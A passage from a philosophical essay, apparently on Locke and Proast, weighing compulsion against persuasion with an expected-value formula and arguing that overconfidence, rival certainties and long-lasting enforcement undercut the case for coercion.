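#### What the numbers leave out

The formula leaves out the harm done by the force itself, so it treats a fine and a war alike. We can include that harm by adding a term *c* to the right side. If *c* is 500, the third case still favours compulsion, by 2,700 to 510. But nobody should start a war over the first case, where even a *c* of 8 would change the answer. The American Civil War killed well over 600,000 soldiers, so *c* can be very large.

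A more serious problem is that the enforcer estimates *g* with the same values that may be mistaken. A resident who thinks killing a lamb is almost as bad as killing a person might set *g* at 100. With *d* at 10, the expected gain is 900. Even if an error would last a thousand years, the expected loss would be only 100, so she should support the ban. Her neighbour, who thinks killing a lamb is trivial, would set *g* near zero, and the formula can't settle their disagreement. Proast thought souls were at stake, so he could have set *g* higher still, but if he had the wrong religion, his penalties would have been leading those souls to hell.

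Slavery is easier in this respect, because people other than the enforcer could estimate how bad it was. Slaves who risked their lives to escape gave evidence of this that did not depend on an abolitionist's theory. Anyone who compares her own cause with abolition should ask whether the supposed victims have given any comparable sign. Lambs struggle when people hurt them, which is some evidence about pain, but they can't tell anybody whether a good life on a hillside makes up for an early death.

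The enforcer has to estimate *p* from her own confidence, and she may be overconfident. If people who feel 90 per cent sure of such things are right only half the time, the first case in the table changes from 9 against 1.3 to 5 against 6.5, which no longer favours compulsion. Anderson's work suggests that this overconfidence will be worst in people who hold power and benefit from the answer, who are also the people most able to compel others.

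Locke's reply to Proast makes the problem worse. Ten rulers with ten incompatible religions might each be 90 per cent sure of their own. Each correctly calculates 9 against 1.3 in the first case and begins to fine dissenters. At most one of them is right, so together they gain at most 10 and lose at least 9 × 13 = 117. Before using her own figure for *p*, an enforcer should therefore ask how often people as sure as she is, with as much power and as much to gain, have turned out to be right.

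The formula also assumes that persuasion always works in the end if the enforcer is right, and that it does no harm if she is wrong. Neither is certain. An eloquent majority, for example, could talk the town into a mistake. The formula also leaves out what the enforcer might learn while she argues, and the possibility that force may turn spectators against a good cause, as Proast feared. And it gives no weight to the farmer's complaint that the decision was his to make, so comparing 9 with 1.3 won't settle the question for people who think coercion violates his rights.

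Of the five numbers, the enforcer has most control over *T*, because it depends on how she compels people. A fine that the council must vote on again every five years might keep a mistake going for 13 years. Tills that hide most of the evidence might keep it going for 1,000, which raises the expected loss from 1.3 to 100. If the operators of a God Machine made the ban permanent, the loss would keep growing for as long as the machine ran. Even a 99 per cent chance of being right would then not be enough, unless persuasion would also have taken for ever.
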